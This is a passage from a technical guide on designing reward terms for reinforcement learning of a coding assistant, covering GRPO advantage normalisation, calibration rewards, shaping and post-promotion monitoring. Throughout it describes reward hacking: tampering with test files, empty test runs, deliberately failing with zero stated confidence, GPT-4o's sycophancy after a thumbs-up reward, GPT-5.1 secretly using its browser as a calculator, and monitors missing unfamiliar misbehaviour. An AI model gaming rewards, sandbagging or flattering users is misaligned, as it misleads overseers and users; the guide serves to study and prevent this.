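| Runs the visible tests | A weak cause | Run an empty test, or ignore the output | Have the software run the tests | Log only |
| Edits test files | A sign of cheating, but sometimes legitimate | Change a settings file instead | Restore the supplied tests before scoring | Fix the environment and log attempts |
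| Length of answer | A side effect with a cost | Pad, or leave out useful explanation | Correct the length bias in the training objective | Log with an alert at both ends |
| Stated confidence | Its accuracy is part of the goal, but its level is not | Always claim to be certain | None as simple | Don't reward the level, but try a score for accuracy |

Whether to penalise edits to test files depends on the second question. Penalising every edit would punish legitimate work, and penalising only suspicious edits would rely on a judge that the assistant might learn to fool. Restoring the supplied tests removes the benefit of tampering, and attempts to edit them are still useful evidence of what the assistant is trying to do.

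The developers should first check whether the training objective is causing the drift in answer length. After that, they need to know when answers are unusually long or short, but neither a longer nor a shorter answer is better in itself.

Stated confidence is the only one of the four metrics I would trial as a reward, and only after changing what it measures. Rewarding high confidence would teach the assistant to claim certainty, and rewarding low confidence would teach it to hedge. The developers can instead subtract a penalty of $w(c - y)^2$ from the reward, where $c$ is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. If the assistant succeeds 53.6% of the time, the average penalty is $0.464w$ if it always claims certainty and $0.249w$ if it always states 53.6%.

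The assistant could exploit this version too, by failing on purpose and stating zero confidence to avoid the penalty. But it would then earn nothing for the task, whereas an honest attempt with success rate $p$ earns $p - wp(1-p)$ on average if the assistant states $p$ as its confidence. That average is never negative if $w$ is at most 1, so deliberate failure never scores better than an honest attempt. The score would still train the assistant to predict whether its code will pass the hidden tests, not whether the code is good. The engineers' verdicts should therefore stay out of the reward, so that they can be used to check whether the assistant's confidence is informative to its users.

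## Choosing the form of the reward term

Even a short trial requires deciding how the metric will enter the reward, which the seven questions don't settle. The usual choice is to add it with a small weight, but under GRPO a small weight can have a large effect, and there are at least four other ways to include the metric.

### Five forms

In the table, $y$ is the main reward (for the coding assistant, 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail), $m$ is the metric and $w$ is its weight.

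| Form | What training uses | When it fits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive bonus or penalty | $y + wm$ | The behaviour matters whether or not the task succeeds | The policy raises $m$ at the expense of $y$, or far past the useful range |
| Capped term | $y + w\min(m, M)$ | More is better only up to a known level $M$ | The policy reaches the cap in the cheapest way |
| Term paid only on success | $y + w\,y\,m$ | A preference among successful attempts | A rollout that cheats on $y$ collects both |
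| Screening | $y$, on unflagged rollouts only | A yes-or-no flag with no obvious weight | Variants that the detector misses spread |
| Constraint | $y - \lambda(m - \tau)$, with $\lambda$ adjusted during the run | A known limit $\tau$ on an unwanted behaviour | The policy hides the behaviour, or $\lambda$ grows until it swamps $y$ |

An additive bonus can work well. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open reasoning model, on programming problems. One version of the reward was for passing tests and staying within 4,000 tokens, and another added a point for code that ran without errors. Under GRPO, the extra point cut the share of programs with errors on the benchmark CodeContests from 14.1% to 3.9%, and the test pass rate rose from 63.2% to 65.6%. But the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 14.2% to 19.3%. The bonus also has a loophole,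 because an empty program runs without errors.

A cap on the bonus would have helped in the earlier example, where the assistant ran the tests 60 times per task. If the bonus stops at four runs, the fifth earns nothing, though four empty runs still earn the full amount. The cap also has to be low enough for answers to reach it. In the legal-style experiment, the length cap was above the token limit, so it never took effect where it was needed. An all-or-nothing threshold doesn't reward partial improvement. If any answer under 4,000 tokens gets a reward of 1, shortening an 8,000-token answer to 5,000 earns nothing, and if every attempt at a task is too long, the reward has no effect on that group of attempts.

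Answer length suits the third form, since a short answer is useful only if it is correct. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared rewarding every short answer with rewarding only correct short answers on AIME, a mathematics competition. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of problems, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded 4,000 tokens. After GRPO training with a reward for every short answer, accuracy fell to 50.2% and 2.1% of answers exceeded that limit. When only correct short answers earned the reward, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of answers exceeded the limit. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the 3.1-point difference in accuracy is about one problem, but the difference in length is large.

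Penalties for harm shouldn't depend on success. If the coding assistant lost reward for deleting a user's files only when the hidden tests passed, it could delete files without penalty in every failed rollout. A penalty larger than 1 would also make failing the tests score higher than passing them after deleting files.

Screening has no weight to set, but developers have to choose when to compute the advantages. Suppose five of eight attempts pass and the detector flags two of those five. If the program drops the flagged attempts first, three passes and three failures remain, with advantages of +1 and −1. If it computes the advantages first and then drops the flagged attempts, the remaining passes keep +0.77 and the failures −1.29. These advantages add up to about −1.5 instead of zero, so on balance the update lowers the probability of the remaining attempts. If the detector flags every passing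 attempt, the first method leaves only failures and no training signal. That could happen often on hard tasks, where most passes are hacks.

### Constraints and their multipliers

A constraint is useful when developers want to keep a behaviour below some level and don't care about reducing it further. Suppose the coding assistant deletes unrelated files in 5% of rollouts and the developers will accept 2%. After each update, the program changes the multiplier by

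$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar m - \tau)\bigr)$$

where $\bar m$ is the current rate, $\tau$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 2$, the penalty for a deletion grows by 0.06 per update and reaches 0.6 after ten updates if nothing changes. Once the rate drops below 2%, the penalty shrinks again. Developers don't have to guess the weight in advance, but they do need to log it, because the same rollout earns a different reward at different times.

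If the assistant can't get below the limit, the multiplier keeps growing until the penalty outweighs almost everything else in the reward. The multiplier depends only on the detected rate, so if the policy learns to delete files in a way the detector misses, the penalty will fall while the deletions continue.

Moskovitz and colleagues applied constraints to over-optimisation in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method and adapts it to a single language-model reward. The developers find the *proxy point*, the reward-model score at which further optimisation stops helping. They then train a policy that stays as close as possible to the original model while a multiplier holds the score at that point. This treats the proxy as a target to meet rather than a quantity to maximise, which fits the rise and fall that Gao and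 colleagues measured. The drawback is the search for the proxy point. In the 2025 version, the developers train policies without a KL penalty and plot their scores against a gold model. They therefore have to over-optimise on purpose, and they need a trustworthy measure of the goal to see where the decline begins.

### When the weight cancels

Suppose the coding assistant's developers add a length penalty of $w$ times the number of tokens divided by 8,000. With $w = 0.01$, an 8,000-token answer loses one hundredth of the reward for a correct answer, which looks negligible.

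Now take a group of eight answers that are all correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 8,000 tokens. The correctness reward is the same for all of them, so only the length penalty varies. Write $\ell_i$ for the length of answer $i$ as a fraction of 8,000. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{-w(\ell_i - \mathrm{mean}(\ell))}{w \cdot \mathrm{std}(\ell)} = -\frac{\ell_i - \mathrm{mean}(\ell)}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}$$

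and the weight cancels. In a mixed group, it doesn't. The table compares the first group with one in which the answers of 1,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 8,000 tokens are right and the other four are wrong.

| Group | Weight | Advantage of the 1,000-token answer | Advantage of the 8,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight right | 0.01 | +1.53 | −1.53 |
| All eight right | 0.1 | +1.53 | −1.53 |
| Four right, four wrong | 0.01 | +1.01 | +0.99 |
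| Four right, four wrong | 0.1 | +1.09 | +0.91 |

At a weight of 0.01, the gap between the shortest and longest correct answers is about 175 times as large in the all-correct group as in the mixed one. Some programs divide by $n - 1$ when computing the standard deviation, which changes ±1.53 to ±1.43, but the weight still cancels. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator doesn't help much either. If that constant is 0.0001, a weight of 0.01 keeps 97% of its effect in the all-correct group, and even a weight of 0.0001 keeps 22%.

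For right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO multiplies differences in reward by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate (*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, 2026). In a group of eight answers, this factor is 2 when half are right and about 3 when seven are. When all eight are right, the rewards differ only because of length, and with $w = 0.01$ the factor jumps to about 350.

The pressure on length therefore grows as the policy improves, even if nobody changes the configuration. If every task were equally hard, almost no groups of eight would be all correct at the assistant's starting success rate of 53.6%, but 43% would be at a success rate of 90%. On tasks that the policy always fails, the shortest wrong answer gets +1.53, so the policy learns to give short wrong answers. Applying the length term only to successful answers removes this incentive but doesn't change what happens in the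 all-correct groups.

A constraint's multiplier cancels in the same way. If all eight attempts in a group pass and the detector flags one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether $\lambda$ is 0.6 or 0.001. Any positive $\lambda$ gives the same advantages in such a group.

The extra term can also mislead people reading the dashboard. A length penalty makes almost all the rewards in a group different, so the share of groups with equal rewards, one of the health measures recommended earlier, drops to near zero even though the tasks are no more informative than before. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that DAPO, a GRPO variant, samples new tasks to replace "silent" groups, those with equal rewards. If the filter uses the total reward, groups whose rewards differ only because of length will pass it. Developers should compute both the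 filter and the health measure from correctness alone.

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a length weight had surprisingly little effect. Under GRPO, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.5 shifted the share of overlong AIME answers by only 0.4 and 0.2 points, though the share rose clearly at 0.25. They attribute the small effect to writing a short answer being much easier than solving the problem, so the model maximised the length reward first, within about 100 steps, whatever the weight. The weight cancelling within a group may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the results were nearly as flat with a method that doesn't allow this.

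### Changing the normalisation

One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this in Dr. GRPO, which also corrects the length bias described earlier. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, so in the all-correct group it is proportional to the weight. The shortest answer in that group gets +0.0044 with a weight of 0.01 and +0.044 with a weight of 0.1, compared with about +0.5 for a correct answer in the mixed group.

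Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same while making wrong answers much shorter. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by answer length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation. Their reward also had only one component.

With two components, dropping the division can go badly. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs:

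| | Average accuracy | Answers in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, and the division would have amplified the format reward in groups where correctness hardly varied. A calibration experiment described below also dropped the division, but its rewards were similar in size, and its models followed the required format almost perfectly.

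The last row of the table is GDPO, the method that gives the paper its name. It normalises each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \frac{m_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(m_k)}{\mathrm{std}(m_k)}$$

and then rescales the totals across the whole batch. The original motivation was lost information. Suppose a task has two yes-or-no rewards and the policy makes two attempts. If one attempt earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice as much for both. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, adopts the method because in a plain sum the component that varies most can dominate, whatever weights the developers intended.

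In the length example, before the rescaling, the shortest of eight correct answers gets 0.015 with a weight of 0.01 and 0.15 with a weight of 0.1. A correct answer in the evenly mixed group gets about 1, so the weight now has the same meaning in both groups. But the rescaling can undo this. If one group in 100 is evenly mixed and the rest are all correct, dividing by the batch's small spread raises the 0.015 to about 0.15. If no group is mixed, the 0.015 rises back to 1.53. The protection is therefore weakest late in training, when the policy solves nearly everything.

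On AIME, GDPO reached 53.1% accuracy when every short answer earned the length reward, with 0.2% of answers over the limit. When only correct short answers earned it, accuracy was 57.7% and 12.3% of answers were over the limit. GRPO had lower accuracy and more answers over the limit with either reward. Of the four accuracies, only the 57.7% was above the untrained model's 55.4%. On most of the other mathematics benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO were within a point or two of each other. The choice of what to reward made as much difference here as the choice of normalisation.

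Whichever method they use, developers can check a new term's weight on saved rollouts by computing the advantages with and without the term. They do this separately for groups whose answers are all correct, all incorrect or mixed. If the term dominates the advantages in one kind of group, its nominal weight is a poor guide to its effect.

### Rewriting a metric that is easy to game

Sometimes the metric's formula is the problem. Stated confidence was the one logged behaviour that seemed worth trying as a reward. Developers usually measure its quality with *expected calibration error*. To compute it, they sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps. A model with zero error is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

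The problem with rewarding low calibration error is that a model that is right 60% of the time can get a perfect score by always saying 60%, which doesn't tell users which answers to trust. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with 30%. A second model that says 90% on the easy tasks and 30% on the hard ones also has zero calibration error, but only the second model helps users decide which answers to check. Calibration error is also calculated over many answers, so it doesn't give a reward for any single rollout.

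The squared-error penalty suggested earlier for the coding assistant solves both problems. With a weight of 1, the reward for one rollout is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is correctness, as before. A right answer earns $1 - (1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1 - (1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

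In the last form, misstating confidence lowers the reward by $(c-p)^2$, so the best choice is $c = p$. The reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so getting better at the task also increases the reward. For the two models above, the average reward is 0.36 for the one that always reports 60% and 0.45 for the one that separates easy tasks from hard ones.

If the coding assistant reports its confidence honestly, raising its success rate from 53.6% to 62% raises its average reward from 0.287 to 0.384. The earlier limit of 1 on the weight still applies, because with a higher weight the assistant can earn more reward on hard tasks by failing on purpose.

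*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the true probability. Examples are squared error and the logarithmic penalty, which is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Any proper rule encourages honesty, but only a bounded one can be added to a correctness reward, with a suitable weight, so that more accurate answers always earn more.

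The logarithmic penalty fails this condition. If a model reports its confidence honestly, correctness minus the logarithmic penalty is negative on average whenever its success rate is below about 65%, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0. The coding assistant, with a success rate of 53.6%, would therefore earn more on average by submitting broken code and reporting zero confidence.

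Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer of −1 with zero confidence. Trained with the logarithmic penalty, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration error was 0.00. Trained with squared error, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time, but its calibration error was slightly worse, at 0.02, even though it was the more useful model.

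### Results of training with a calibration reward

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They rewarded one version only for correctness and gave another the combined reward. One training set was a set of mathematics problems. The other was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would face questions it couldn't reliably answer. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

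| Test data | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness and squared error | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
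| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | Correctness and squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers. A model that always claimed certainty would have the same calibration error, and the trained model's AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with that behaviour. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

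Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. When the researchers gave the correctness-only model the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

Developers can also leave confidence out of the reward and train a separate classifier to predict whether the model's answers are right. Damani and colleagues tested this on the model trained only for correctness. On mathematics, the classifier matched the combined reward's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, but on the six other datasets it did worse than the combined reward, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68.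 It also requires a second large model. Developers who mainly care about familiar tasks could reasonably choose the classifier, because it adds nothing to the reward that the policy could exploit.

The combined reward doesn't fully fix overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks. An average error of 0.21 is still large, and the trained model sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

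Damani and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation because they thought this might help with examples where the model's confidence is very wrong. The division can also undo a reward's design, so that honesty is no longer optimal once rewards are turned into advantages. Suppose the policy succeeds on a task 95% of the time. About 66% of groups of eight answers are then all correct, and in those groups the most confident answers score slightly higher. In the other groups, a confident failure is penalised heavily. Without the division, these two effects balance at a confidence of 95%. The division enlarges the small differences in the all-correct groups, which shifts the balance towards overconfidence. On tasks that the policy nearly always fails, it shifts the balance towards underconfidence. Normalising the calibration reward separately, as GDPO does, has the same flaw.

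### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

Developers often want to reward steps towards success, because success is rare early in training. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the program was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away.

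Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simplified bicycle example. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and a move in the right direction adds an extra 3. A move forwards therefore adds 2 overall and a move back subtracts 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough gets more reward than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The developers choose a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state $s$ that estimates how promising it is. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

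$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the extra rewards telescope, meaning that each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The total extra reward depends only on the potentials of the first and last states. If the final potential is 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on what the policy did, so the policies that were best before are still best. In Klassen's example, a move forwards now earns +3 and a move back −3, so a round trip leaves only the penalties for the two moves. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of extra reward that depends on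 moves between states can change which policy is best.

For the coding assistant, the potential could be the share of visible tests that currently pass. A bonus for every newly passing test would give the assistant 0.3 each time it broke three of ten tests and fixed them again. With the potential-based version, breaking them subtracts 0.3 from the total reward and fixing them adds it back.

The guarantee is only that the best policies under the original reward, flaws included, remain the best. If the hidden tests can be fooled, shaping doesn't reduce the incentive to fool them. The guarantee also doesn't cover which policy a training run of limited length will reach, or whether it will get there faster. Ng and colleagues report much shorter learning times with good potentials, but a misleading potential can send the policy in the wrong direction at first. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping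 and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several standard algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different estimates of each action's value, so it gives the learner a head start but no new information about the goal.

Under ordinary GRPO, potential-based shaping may do nothing. GRPO adds up the reward for a whole rollout, and all attempts at a task start from the same state. If the final potential is 0, every attempt gets the same extra amount, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping is therefore useful only with methods that assign credit to individual steps, such as PPO with its second model. The final potential needs to be 0 even for rollouts cut off at the token limit. Otherwise the extra amount becomes a bonus for ending with many visible tests passing, which the assistant can earn by writing code that handles only those tests.

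### A bonus accepted at a small cost

DeepSeek turned a measure of language consistency into a reward when training its reasoning model R1, because the model's written reasoning tended to mix languages during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment that tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward, but stayed stable with it. Performance on mathematics was about the same in both cases, and performance on coding was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read.

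The answers to most of the earlier questions clearly favour rewarding this metric. Training on correctness alone was making the behaviour worse, and the developers wanted readable reasoning for its own sake. The easiest way to earn the reward is to write in one language, which is also the result they wanted. Anyone can check whether it worked by reading a few rollouts.

The decision to reward consistent language is easy to defend because DeepSeek compared training with and without the reward and could state how much the reward reduced performance. The comparison covers only a smaller model, which DeepSeek had already trained on the same starting data as R1, so the effect on R1 could be different. Consistent language also doesn't show that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

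## Watching a promoted metric and withdrawing it, with three cases from deployed models

Suppose the coding assistant's developers promote the one metric that seemed worth a trial, the squared-error penalty on stated confidence, with a weight of 1. Since training shrinks the penalty directly, they have to judge the term by the measures they kept out of the reward. An invented run might go like this:

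| Updates since promotion | Average confidence penalty | Hidden tests passed | Work the engineers accept | Tasks with stated confidence below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| 400 | 0.23 | 55% | 47% | 4% |
| 800 | 0.19 | 55% | 47% | 9% |
| 1,200 | 0.14 | 53% | 41% | 21% |

For the first 400 updates, the term seems to work. Between 400 and 800 the penalty keeps shrinking but nothing else improves, and by 1,200 the engineers accept less of the work. Judging by the last column, this is probably because the assistant has started to give up on hard tasks. If it can solve a task 5% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, while broken code with zero confidence earns 0. Honest attempts still score higher, but they would have earned 0.05 with the hidden tests alone, so the new term has removed 95% of the incentive to try.

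### Comparing the reward with the held-out measures

The most useful plot shows how much each measure has changed since promotion, next to the same measure in a control run without the reward term.

| Rewarded metric | Held-out measures | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improve | The term is working | Continue |
| Improves | Stay flat | The useful gains are over, or the policy has found an empty way to score | Pause, read rollouts and collect more verdicts |
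| Improves | Get worse | Gaming, or neglect of something the reward leaves out | Stop |
| Stays flat | Get worse | Another part of training, or a broken measure | Look at the control run |

If the engineers read 100 rollouts a week and accept about half, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two weeks is about 14 percentage points, so the fall from 47% to 41% could easily be chance. Pooling four weeks at each end narrows the margin to about 7 points, but it takes too long.

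A paired comparison gives more evidence for the same reading time. The engineers judge the current model and a checkpoint from just before promotion on the same 100 tasks, without knowing which is which. If their verdicts differ on 20 tasks and favour the older checkpoint on 15, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a 10-point drop, which two separate weekly samples could easily miss.

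The stopping rules the developers wrote before the trial should still apply after it. When one triggers, the damage has usually been building for some time, so the developers should return to a checkpoint earlier than the last one before the alarm. In the table, checkpoint 400 is the last at which the penalty and the engineers' verdicts had improved together. Developers therefore need to keep old checkpoints for at least as long as it takes to detect a decline, and always keep one from before the promotion.

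The held-out measure also has to stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a score of 62.6 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader marks with checklists. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports 55.7 for GPT-5.4, using an updated version of the benchmark and shorter answers. A curve combining the two cards would show a drop of about 7 points that may have nothing to do with training. OpenAI recomputed the older models' scores for the new card, and developers should do the same with old checkpoints whenever they change a measure.

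The GPT-5.5 card also corrects HealthBench scores for length, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The correction moves GPT-5.1 from the highest score of the five models compared, 64.2, to the lowest, 50.9, because its answers averaged 4,222 characters. If a reward favoured long answers, training on it would probably raise the uncorrected benchmark score too, and the increase would look like independent confirmation that the answers had improved.

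### Signs in the rollouts

When a measure changes, developers should find out which tasks caused the change. On a set of difficult prompts, GPT-5.5's share of acceptable answers in the hate category was 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text. Its policies allow such translations, so the fault was in the measure. In other cases, a change that appears mostly in one type of task points to a reward that applies only to that type.

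Gaming can also change the text in ways nobody thought to count. A program can compare current rollouts with those from before the promotion and list the words, phrases and formatting that have become much more common. Most items on the list will be harmless, but the comparison doesn't require anyone to guess the trick in advance.

Another sign is growing disagreement between the training judge and a held-out judge about the same rollouts. Continued agreement doesn't rule out a problem, because separate judges can make the same mistakes. Disagreement also doesn't show which judge is wrong. A monitor of GPT-5.4's written reasoning did worse than it had with GPT-5 on two groups of evaluations. OpenAI read the disputed cases from one group, which tests for scheming, and found that the monitor often flagged generally suspicious behaviour while the grader checked for one specific failure. OpenAI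 concluded that this mismatch caused much of the apparent decline.

Developers can also estimate how well a monitor will catch tricks that its instructions don't mention. OpenAI tested this by removing one known category of misbehaviour at a time from its monitor's instructions. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4. Of the transcripts that should have been rated 3, the reduced monitor rated 95% at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. A serious but unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour might therefore appear in the logs without reaching a reviewer. The coding assistant's developers could test the tampering detector the same way, by deleting every mention of settings files from its instructions and checking whether it still catches that trick.

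### User feedback in GPT-4o

OpenAI deliberately promoted a metric in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

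The ratings were informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, among other things, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI calls this explanation an "early assessment". Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

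In the coding assistant, two reward terms that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose its developers add a length penalty that subtracts 0.01 from the reward for a full-length answer. On a task with a 5% success rate, a full-length honest attempt then earns 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075 on average, which is less than a short, deliberately broken answer with zero confidence earns. The honest attempt would have scored higher than the broken answer under either term alone, earning 0.0025 with only the confidence term and 0.04 with only the length term. Developers therefore have to test the combined reward, even if each term has passed its own trial.

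Before launch, the GPT-4o update generally looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. It weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and decided to launch the update.

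The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update trained the model on that kind of feedback. Good ratings in the tests therefore partly reflected how well that training had worked. The testers' impressions were vaguer but independent of the new reward.

The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

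### The browser as a calculator

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, a habit that was harder for users to notice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call this *calculator hacking* and describe it as a new form of reward hacking. They say it is the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 models they studied.

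The most likely cause is a reward for using the web tool, regardless of what the model used it for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives no training cause, so this is an inference from the behaviour.

Rewards for tool use can also fail in the opposite direction, by teaching a model to avoid tools. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images and can crop them with a tool. The first version of its tool reward gave a perfect score to answers that used no tools, and the model learned never to use them. Its developers then added a full bonus for using at least one tool, and the model stopped avoiding them. Because a single pointless crop would also earn this bonus, the reward curves can confirm that the model uses the tool, but not that using it helps.

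Williams and colleagues describe a method that can find such habits before release:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, each cut off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and add anything important to the list of tracked categories.
4. Fix a grader's instructions for each category and estimate its rate.
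5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

OpenAI established only in retrospect that its automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Its announcement of the method says in one place that it "was able to surface" the behaviour before release, which is easy to misread as meaning that the search found it at the time.

OpenAI now tracks the habit in later models. The GPT-5.4 system card lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", one of several deceptive behaviours whose rates OpenAI estimated before release to check for regressions. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to cause very significant increases in misaligned behaviour. But on real traffic, Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. If those rates come from their full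 samples of about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, they amount to about 22 and 246 cases, which is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference in rates.

Their forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, which was about 21 times too low and their largest error for that model. They had improved the forecast after the release but finalized it before looking at the results. Assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which would explain the low forecast but not why the habit became three times as common. Across the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

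The GPT-5.5 card repeats the checks for deceptive behaviour and reports some higher and some lower rates than for GPT-5.4. OpenAI warns that the estimates are probably biased, since simulated and real traffic from the same model give different rates. Such a regression check is useful for finding things to investigate, but a low estimate isn't enough to conclude that a behaviour is gone.

### A reward for nerdy answers

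In the third case, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. OpenAI meant to reward that style but unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

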